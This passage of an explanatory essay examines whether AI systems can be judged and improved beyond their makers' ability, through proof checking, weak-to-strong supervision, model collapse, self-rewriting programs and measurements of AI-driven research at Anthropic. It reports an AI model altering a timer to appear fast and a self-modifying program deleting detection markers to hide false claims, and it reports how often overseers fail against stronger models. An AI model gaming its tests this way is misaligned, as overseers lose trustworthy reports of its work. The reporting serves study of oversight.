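Physics also limits AI, because signals can't travel faster than light and chips have to get rid of their heat. These limits are probably far above human intelligence. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Today's chips may need far more energy than a brain to do the same thinking, but the brain shows that physics allows thinking with much less. Progress could still stall for decades below these limits if the next improvements cost more than anybody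 can pay or depend on experiments that nobody can speed up.

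## Whether a maker can judge work it could not have produced

Every method of building a system more capable than its maker needs a checker, meaning a person, test or program that can tell better work from worse. Searching through a million candidates is useless if nothing picks out the good ones. The machinist's third plate helped only while he could see a smear of colour, and one relay team of programmers failed because nobody spotted a faulty line of code.

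People can enjoy a meal they could not have cooked, which suggests that judging work does not always take the ability to produce it. How far this holds depends on the kind of work. People who doubt that products can surpass their makers often assume that judging and making take the same ability, so that a maker choosing among a thousand candidates could not recognise one beyond its own level. In this section, the maker is whoever has to accept or reject the work, whether a person or an AI system.

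### Answers that are easy to check

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that 2^67 − 1 is not a prime number by multiplying two numbers on a blackboard:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

Cole reportedly said that finding the two factors took him three years of Sundays, but anyone who knows long multiplication can check them in an hour. Even with computers, finding factors can still take far longer than checking them. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core, while a laptop can multiply the factors back together in a fraction of a second.

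Computer scientists group such problems in a class called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If somebody supplies the 300 names, a program only has to look up 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every set of 300.

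The definition covers only "yes" answers. If a stronger searcher reports that no such group exists, it may have no short proof to offer. Nor has anyone proved that finding answers to problems in NP is harder than checking them. Whether it is harder is the P versus NP question, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. If the two classes are the same, every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find in the technical sense, although the method might still be too slow to use.

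### Questioning a stronger party

A checker can do more if it can ask questions. Suppose a friend claims to taste the difference between two colas that you can't tell apart. You secretly pour one or the other, 20 times, and ask which it is. A friend who was only guessing would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 right. If your friend does get them all right, you will be convinced that the colas differ, even though you still can't taste the difference.

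In the 1980s computer scientists turned this idea into the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak checker puts random questions to a much stronger prover that it does not trust. In one method, the prover claims that a certain polynomial, g, adds up to S over every combination of 100 inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. There are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, so the checker can't do the sum. Instead:

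1. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable, g₁(x), which is supposed to be the total when the first input is left as x.
2. The checker confirms that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = S. It then picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify the value g₁(r).
3. This is the same kind of claim with one input fewer, so they repeat the process until every input has a random value. The checker then calculates g once, at those values.

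If S is wrong, the correct g₁ will fail the test in step 2, so the prover has to send a false one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. At a random r, the false polynomial therefore almost certainly gives a false value, which the prover has to defend in the next round. The same thing happens each round until the last step, when the checker calculates the value itself and finds the error. If the polynomials have degree 3 and the arithmetic uses about 10^18 different numbers, the chance that a false claim gets through all 100 rounds is at most 300 in 10^18.

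Carsten Lund, Fortnow and two colleagues devised the method in 1990 and used it to check the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. Nobody knows how to compute it quickly for large grids. Adi Shamir then showed that interactive proofs work for every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include working out who wins some board games under perfect play. In principle, a checker can therefore judge answers far beyond its own ability to find them, as long as the problem has an exact mathematical statement and the prover can answer the questions.

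### Proofs that no person had found

Mathematical proofs are the best practical case. Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013 to prove programs correct, lets people write mathematics in a form that a computer can check. A small core program called the kernel checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. The kernel could not find an interesting proof itself, but it checks every proof the same way, whether a person or a program wrote it.

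On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by one of its models, with results on 372 long-standing mathematical problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns long lists of equations such as x₃ − x₇ = 5, in which the numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Suppose some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. According to the conjecture, if the clock has enough hours, finding values that satisfy even 1% of them is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

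*Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how one expert came to understand the proof. Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009 without proving it. The proof came with a Lean version, so a computer could confirm it when apparently no person had understood it. Moshkovitz could not read the paper without help from an AI system. She studied it for a few weeks with Khot, several other experts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and by the end of October she was giving talks that explained its main ideas.

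A result about the permanent followed seven weeks later. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. It differs from the determinant, ad − bc, only in a sign, but computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large grids. The formula for the permanent of a 13-by-13 grid has more than six billion terms, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot be calculated efficiently using only additions and multiplications, a statement usually written VP ≠ VNP.

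Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof by an AI model of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows an n-by-n grid needs at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) operations, apart from a constant in the exponent. No fixed power of n is enough, because n^k equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for any k. Anthropic stated in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked the proof. Three independently written programs had checked it, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

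VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P versus NP but does not settle it. Fortnow thinks P versus NP is still far out of reach for people and machines. Root.cz reports that after the November results, Aaronson felt for the first time that an answer might not be far away.

Length is no obstacle to this kind of checking. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the result was 17.4 million lines of Lean, as *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) records. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to get through it. Others soon confirmed that the code did what it was supposed to do and cut it to 300,000 lines and then 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

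### What the kernel leaves to people

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but somebody still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. If a careless definition of "prime number" left no primes at all, Lean would accept a proof that every prime is even. Reading the definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, but a mistake in them can make a valid proof useless.

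In OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found a milder mismatch between the Lean code and the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code still solves the problem. OpenAI said its models might have come up with two different proofs.

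Only some of the papers in the October release were formally checked in Lean. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 within a day. All three withdrawn papers lacked Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). Aaronson mentions that one result, on the Hodge conjecture, failed because of a sign error. Three papers are too few for a reliable error rate, and mathematicians may find more mistakes as they read. Human checking was often limited before AI too. A specialist in an obscure field once told Grossman that perhaps 20 or 30 people in the world could understand her work.

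A correct proof can still be of little use to people. The Navier–Stokes paper runs to 166 dense pages, and in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it. No kernel can check whether a new concept is fruitful. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with a maker of mathematical videos, Patel raises the problem that confirming a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. Confirmation took longer for Copernicus, who in 1543 published his case that the Earth goes round the Sun. Nobody measured the resulting shift in a star's position until 1838.

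### Learning from a weaker teacher

Most intellectual work has no equivalent of Lean. If AI systems become better than people at planning a city or judging whether a program is safe, people will have to train and supervise them with judgements that are sometimes wrong. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a small language model in the role of the person:

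1. They trained a weak model on questions with correct answers, then had it answer new questions, making some mistakes.
2. They trained a much stronger model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

Their measure was the share of the gap between the weak model and the well-taught strong model that the badly taught one closed:

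performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (well-taught student − weak teacher)

For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the well-taught copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was four years older. The researchers then changed the training to let the student keep an answer it was confident about, even if the teacher disagreed. That raised the figure to nearly 80% when the two models differed greatly in ability. GPT-4 recovered less of the gap on chess puzzles, and almost none with the weakest teachers. It did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, recovering only about 10% with the original training method. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to the judgements that people have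 to make when they train such systems.

A student can beat its teacher because it may be unable to copy the teacher's mistakes. Moses Charikar and colleagues proved a simple version of this in 2024. If errors are average squared differences, then under certain conditions:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student's disagreement with the teacher is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The main conditions are that the student can learn the right answer and that any blend of two learnable answers is also learnable. A student flexible enough to reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes gains nothing, because the disagreement is then zero.

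Burns and colleagues pointed out that their test may have been too easy. GPT-4 had been trained on a lot of text by people who were good at these tasks, so the weak labels mostly had to draw out what it had already learned. A system with abilities that no person has would have no such text to learn from. It might also predict human errors very well, and so learn to repeat them.

Another approach is to have two strong systems argue in front of a weaker judge, who only has to decide which made the better case. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models defended opposite answers to a question about a story the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

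In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) then estimated how often such supervision would succeed as the difference in ability grows. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist a stronger opponent, and fitted curves to the results. Against an opponent 400 Elo points stronger, which in chess would win about 91% of the points, they estimated that the overseer would succeed 52% of the time in debates, 14% in Mafia, a game about spotting liars, and 10% when looking for a security flaw hidden in code. These are extrapolations from games, but they suggest that a weak judge's chance of success depends heavily on the form of the contest.

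Similarly, in their 2026 survey of research on self-improving AI, Chen and colleagues found that reported improvement tends to be larger with stronger feedback. They rank sources of feedback from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's opinion of its own work. In one study they describe, nine language models revised their own literary translations. The revisions read more smoothly, but the models were much less consistent at correcting errors in meaning. AI agents have also begun to research how weak models can supervise strong ones.

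### When the measure is wrong

A checker that is right nearly all the time can still fail badly when it is used to pick the best of many candidates. Suppose a program grades essays accurately, except that one essay in 1,000 contains a quirk that earns it full marks regardless of quality. If a maker picks the highest-scoring of 10 essays, the chance that a quirk decides the choice is about 1%. If the maker uses the same grader to pick from 10,000, at least one such essay is almost certain to be among them, and it will score higher than nearly every accurately graded one.

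Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022. They used one large model as a stand-in for true human preferences and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then optimised a chatbot's replies against an imitation while also recording the true score. When they simply picked the reply with the highest imitation score from n candidates, the true score followed a curve of this form:

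true score = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the replies from what the chatbot would normally write, and it grows slowly with n. The constant α is how fast the true score rises at first, and β is how quickly the imitation's flaws slow and then reverse that rise. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the imitation's score keeps rising. The true score improved more before its peak when the imitation was larger or trained on more examples.

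Later systems showed the same problem in engineering work. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. In a task to speed up a program, o3 altered the timer so that the program always appeared fast. On a larger set of software tasks, METR found such behaviour in fewer than 1% of attempts. One difference was that o3 could often see the scoring code in the research tasks. Chen and colleagues describe a less blatant case, in which automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to check.

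A flawed measure is still useful if the maker stops optimising for it early enough. It is hard to know when to stop, because Gao and colleagues could find where the true scores peaked only by checking those scores, and a maker who had them would not need the flawed measure.

### Training on one's own output

Errors can also build up without strong optimisation if a system learns only from its own work. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

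Rare subjects disappear first. Suppose 1% of texts mention a certain kind of tower, and each generation learns from a sample of 100 texts. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that the sample contains no mention of the tower. If so, the next model never learns or writes about it, so no later generation can recover it. As this repeats, common subjects gradually replace rare ones.

The researchers' main test threw away all the original text after the first round. When they kept 10% of it in every round, the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) went further and kept all the earlier data, real and generated, adding each new batch to the pile. For a simple statistical model, they could calculate the difference exactly. Let E be the error of the first model that comes from noise in its data. After n generations, this part of the error is:

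- n × E if each batch replaces the last
- at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²) × E if the batches accumulate

The sum in brackets never exceeds about 1.64 for any n. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times as large with replacement, but less than two thirds larger with accumulation. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

Filtering also helps. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that a model could learn from generated data without collapsing if a checker, even an imperfect one, first removed enough of the bad examples. AlphaZero is an extreme case because it trained only on games it played against itself, and the rules of chess determined each result.

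Some researchers remain pessimistic. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, cite a result that even a tiny fraction of generated data in a training set can stop a model from improving as the set grows. This is consistent with Gerstgrasser's result, which shows that errors stay within a limit but does not show that they keep shrinking. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight meanings of "model collapse" in the research by 2025, and people who disagree about whether collapse is inevitable often use different definitions.

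Hector Zenil's *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (January 2026) makes the most general argument against closed loops. In Zenil's model, a share α of the training data in each round comes from outside and the system generates the rest. If α shrinks towards zero, the system loses variety, as in the example of the towers, and its picture of the world drifts at random because there is too little outside data to correct it. In a simple random drift, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the system drifts about ten times as far in 100 rounds as in one.

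Like the argument from Kolmogorov complexity, this one applies to a system with no outside correction. It does not apply to a program that generates proofs and learns only from those that Lean accepts, because an exact checker stops false proofs from entering the training data. Zenil argues that imperfect checkers don't offer the same protection. A shrinking share of real data is also not enough to cause collapse. In Gerstgrasser's experiments, the share also fell towards zero, but the real data remained in the training set and the error stayed bounded. Zenil proposes combining language models with methods that search for short programs that explain the data.

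### Approving a successor

For improvement to compound, a maker has to judge a whole system that will produce work nobody has seen. Deep Blue's programmers could judge it by playing it against strong opponents and counting the wins, even though they could not predict its moves. A wrong judgment matters more if the system will replace its maker or design the next system.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a very strict standard for programs that rewrite themselves. Part of his Gödel machine works on its task while another part searches for proofs about the machine's own code. The machine changes its code only when it has proved that doing so now will bring more benefit than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. This comparison includes every other rewrite it might find later, so the machine has no reason to wait for a better one.

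The proof is only as reliable as the machine's assumptions about its surroundings, and for most real tasks nobody can write those assumptions down completely. The machine may also be unable to find a proof for some useful changes in a reasonable time. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change to a program, whether it is an improvement. Schmidhuber's machine would skip any change it couldn't prove useful.

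A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 creates a further difficulty. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and is designed to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Before building it, the machine must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Since both use the same axioms, the machine must in effect prove that its own proofs are always right.

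Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. Such a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. Suppose P is "0 = 1". Since the system can prove that 0 = 1 is false, proving the statement for this P would let it prove that it never proves 0 = 1. That would be a proof of its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 to be impossible.

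The machine can still approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can only approve one with even weaker axioms. If the first machine starts with ten extra assumptions about which proofs to trust and each generation uses one up, none are left after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

This barrier only prevents the maker from approving all of the successor's proofs in advance, so it is less serious than it sounds. If the successor hands over each proof, the maker can check them one at a time, as people did with Lean in 2026. That works for a system that proves theorems, but not for one that has to act quickly or in situations nobody has described formally. The maker could also accept high probability instead of proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an idealised reasoner that comes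 to trust its own later beliefs in this way, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

Researchers who build self-improving programs have mostly given up on proof and use tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in May 2025, is a program that solves coding tasks with the help of a language model and can rewrite its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions. In each round it:

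1. picks a version from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants
2. has that version study its own failures and change its own code
3. tests the result on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works.

Over 80 rounds, the program's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%, and its score on another test, Polyglot, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. It had improved its own tools for editing files, for instance, and had started trying several solutions and choosing the best. Many improvements carried over when the researchers swapped in a different language model. Keeping the archive also mattered, because some of the best versions descended from ones that had scored poorly.

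The machine partly meets the definition of recursive improvement, since a better coding program is also better at changing its own code. Progress was slower when the researchers prevented updates to the part that made the changes. But the language model, the rules for choosing versions and the tests that scored them stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2026 successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators change along with the programs.

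Tests give much weaker assurance than a proof. If a successor passes all of 200 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence, and that assumes its later tasks resemble the tests. *My Christmas gift* (Aaronson, 2025) describes the fear that methods with only experimental support will stop working when people face an AI system far more intelligent than they are.

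The Darwin Gödel Machine provided a small example of how a test can fail. Its language model sometimes produced false claims that it had run a tool, and the researchers asked the program to reduce them. They detected the claims using special markers in the program's records. One version achieved a perfect score by removing the markers, so the false claims continued but the test no longer detected them. The researchers noticed because they could read the change in the code, which would be much harder if the successor were a neural network with billions of parameters.

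## What AI development shows so far

AI companies use their current models to write code, run experiments and help train the next models. If a product can speed up work on its successor, these companies should be improving their models faster than before. Anthropic is the best case to examine because it has published figures on its own research and let outsiders look at its internal data. Here the maker is the whole company, including its staff, computers and existing models, and the product is its next Claude model.

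### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Researchers from METR, the AI evaluation group, worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. A post by thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes long extracts.

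METR's main figure is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Based on everything they have seen, METR's researchers also think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

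This is relevant to the compounding claim only if AI caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from using AI. Suppose the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase is due to AI. Other causes would then have raised the pace to 1.2 times its old level, and AI would have raised it from 1.2 to 2 times that level, a factor of about 1.7.

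People still direct the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. So far, this is closer to Engelbart's plan to give people better tools than to Good's idea of a machine that designs its own successor.

METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. That counts against the view that gains are about to stall, but only for one year and one company. METR's researchers changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more information. They are not confident in their final view.

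### What could bias the estimate

The index is based on few models, so a handful of scores can change the result. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had earlier put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, whose training finished between July and October. thezvi thinks that, with only the public models, someone could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain, but outsiders can't test them.

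The starting period matters just as much. METR warns that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 13 points a year instead of 10, a rise to 19 would be an acceleration of only about 1.5 times. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* similarly suggested that Mythos's high scores might have been a fluke, the result of an unusually large training run, or a sign that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors. METR's later data make the first two explanations less likely, but Anthropic may still have been catching up.

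A different explanation is that a new kind of model began a faster trend. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that two straight lines best fit three measures of ability, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as other changes in training, so Epoch AI could not separate the causes. A fourth measure showed no acceleration.

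The starting period in METR's comparison includes models of both kinds, so its average may understate how fast Anthropic was already improving by 2025. Part of the apparent acceleration could then come from a change in method that people made, which would make the acceleration weaker evidence that models speed up research on their successors.

The index also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Training works best on such tasks, so the scores may rise faster than the models' usefulness on vaguer work. A 10-point gain also may not mean the same amount of improvement at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Chalmers's argument about intelligence had the same problem.

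Some possible errors go the other way. METR notes that several growth rates had risen further in recent months and that the index has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world capabilities. The result also deserves a little more weight because METR's researchers had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising. They expected diminishing returns and a continued dependence on more computing power.

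Outsiders cannot judge much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on the reason. He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but acknowledged that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check.

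METR and Anthropic also differed over how to describe AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

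The two numbers are closer than they look because they use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its past pace, whereas Anthropic compared it with what the pace would be now without AI. By the calculation above, AI might account for a factor of only 1.7 in a doubled pace. That factor would be somewhat larger if measured against no AI at all, because Anthropic's staff already used some AI tools during the earlier period.

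### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research and development Claude does. It rated work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without any person). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

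Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

"Lead" means less here than it sounds, since a person still chooses the task and supervises it. Anthropic also based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that nobody has agreed on a standard method and that using AI to assess AI's work carries risks.

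The figure shows that the current product helps to make its successor, which is one of Sunehag's two conditions for recursive improvement, but not that each successor takes less work than the last. By Amdahl's formula, if Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole process would be only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain needed to double the speed would have to come from the larger share of work that people and Claude do together.

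According to thezvi, Todd extrapolated from the rise from 1% to 26% in six months and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But a company will probably first hand over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check. If the remaining work is harder to delegate, the rise will slow before it reaches 100%, and these figures can't rule that out.

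### Why lines of code are a weak measure

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

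Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much more research eight times as much code would bring, which depends on how much extra research each extra piece of code allows. If 1% more code brings 0.4% more research, eight times as much code brings 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times as much research. If 1% more code brings only 0.2% more research, the result is about 1.5 times as much. In every economic model Kwa considered, coding agents alone made a researcher more than twice as productive, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

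Kwa's argument assumes that a line of code is as good as before and that Claude doesn't use more lines than a person would for the same job. If Claude uses twice as many, the real increase is fourfold, and the 2.3 in the example falls to 1.7. Passing a test doesn't guarantee quality either. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that had passed an automatic test. Anthropic says many of its staff now consider Claude's code about as good as the company's human-written code, though not all agree.

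Much of the extra code may also do little for the next model. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because the company would probably never have assigned anyone to make them.

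### Why self-reported speed is a weak measure

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thought the true gain was somewhat smaller. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from shortly before Anthropic announced the model, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast.

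By October, staff who used the strongest internal model reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's.

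An experiment from early 2025 shows how wrong such answers can be. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI (Second Thoughts, *Not So Fast*). Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (METR, 2025), but the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% more productive.

AI tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure no longer applies to programmers today. The finding about people's estimates may still hold, but researchers now have trouble repeating the test. When METR (2026) ran a second study, some programmers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they might have had to do them without it. The study therefore missed many of the cases with the largest gains, and METR concluded that its new estimate was probably too low. Lower pay, $50 an hour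 instead of $150, may have contributed. As AI tools improve, measuring their effect matters more, but this design becomes less useful because fewer people will agree to work without them.

Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. In a survey described in May, METR (2026) asked separately how AI tools had changed the speed and the value of people's work around March 2026. Someone who finishes a ten-hour task in two hours works five times as fast on it, but the value of their day's work may hardly change if the task was a minor convenience they would otherwise have skipped. Also in May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying, in its February risk report, on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

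Even accurate reports of productivity would not show how much faster the company progresses. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that staff would need to be about five times as fast, rather than about 40 times.

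The disagreement has a large effect on estimates of progress. If a fivefold gain in staff speed doubles the rate of progress, and each further percentage gain has the same effect, a 12-fold gain would make progress 2.9 times as fast. If doubling the rate takes a 40-fold gain, the same 12-fold gain would make progress only 1.6 times as fast. So even if staff are right about their own speed, the company's progress could be close to either end of METR's range.

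### Agents that do their own research

In April 2026 Anthropic had AI agents research how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, the problem Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI. The agents proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings with one another. As in the OpenAI study, the score was the share of the performance gap recovered.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days. The "4x" is 97 divided by 23, so it compares scores, not speed. Two people working full time for a week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total.

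The agents did better on this problem than the people who set it. This supports the unaided claim with evidence from research rather than from a game or calculation. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic reports that the result "didn't transfer cleanly" to the large models it uses. The difficulty with transfer weakens the case for compounding, since a method helps with the next model only if it works on a model of that kind.

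Anthropic also has a standard test in which Claude must speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The new program has to pass the same checks as the old one. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The test is strong evidence for the unaided claim on work of this kind. It also matters for compounding, because faster training programs would let Anthropic train more models on the same computers. But engineers have already put a lot of effort into the programs that train its largest models, so the same skill would probably speed those up much less. The human figure is for one working day at most, so the test doesn't settle the aided claim, which depends on how far a person might get in a month with the older Claude as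 a helper.

Humans still choose what to work on, and many people think this is the part that matters most. Anthropic tested how well Claude makes such choices, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw the session up to that point and suggested the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared that suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

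Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so those numbers do not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. A test built from Claude's mistakes would favour the humans. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments, although the judge was also a Claude model.

Anthropic argues more broadly that research depends less on rare insights than people suppose. Ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude does this well. If that is right, a company could speed up its research a great deal without a model that chooses good problems. But a new idea might also start the next period of fast progress when an existing method stops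 producing gains, as Sunehag's account of successive methods suggests. Anthropic lists the need for such an idea as one way the present trend could stall, though it considers a stall unlikely.

### A small closed loop

Researchers can study self-improvement more closely in a system small enough to follow from start to finish. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Recursa*, built one at Alibaba that learns to answer questions about a law firm's documents without a human expert or a stronger model. It first reads the documents and writes notes on what they contain and where to find things. It then repeats four steps:

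1. Several copies of a model attempt practice tasks, using the notes and instructions written so far.
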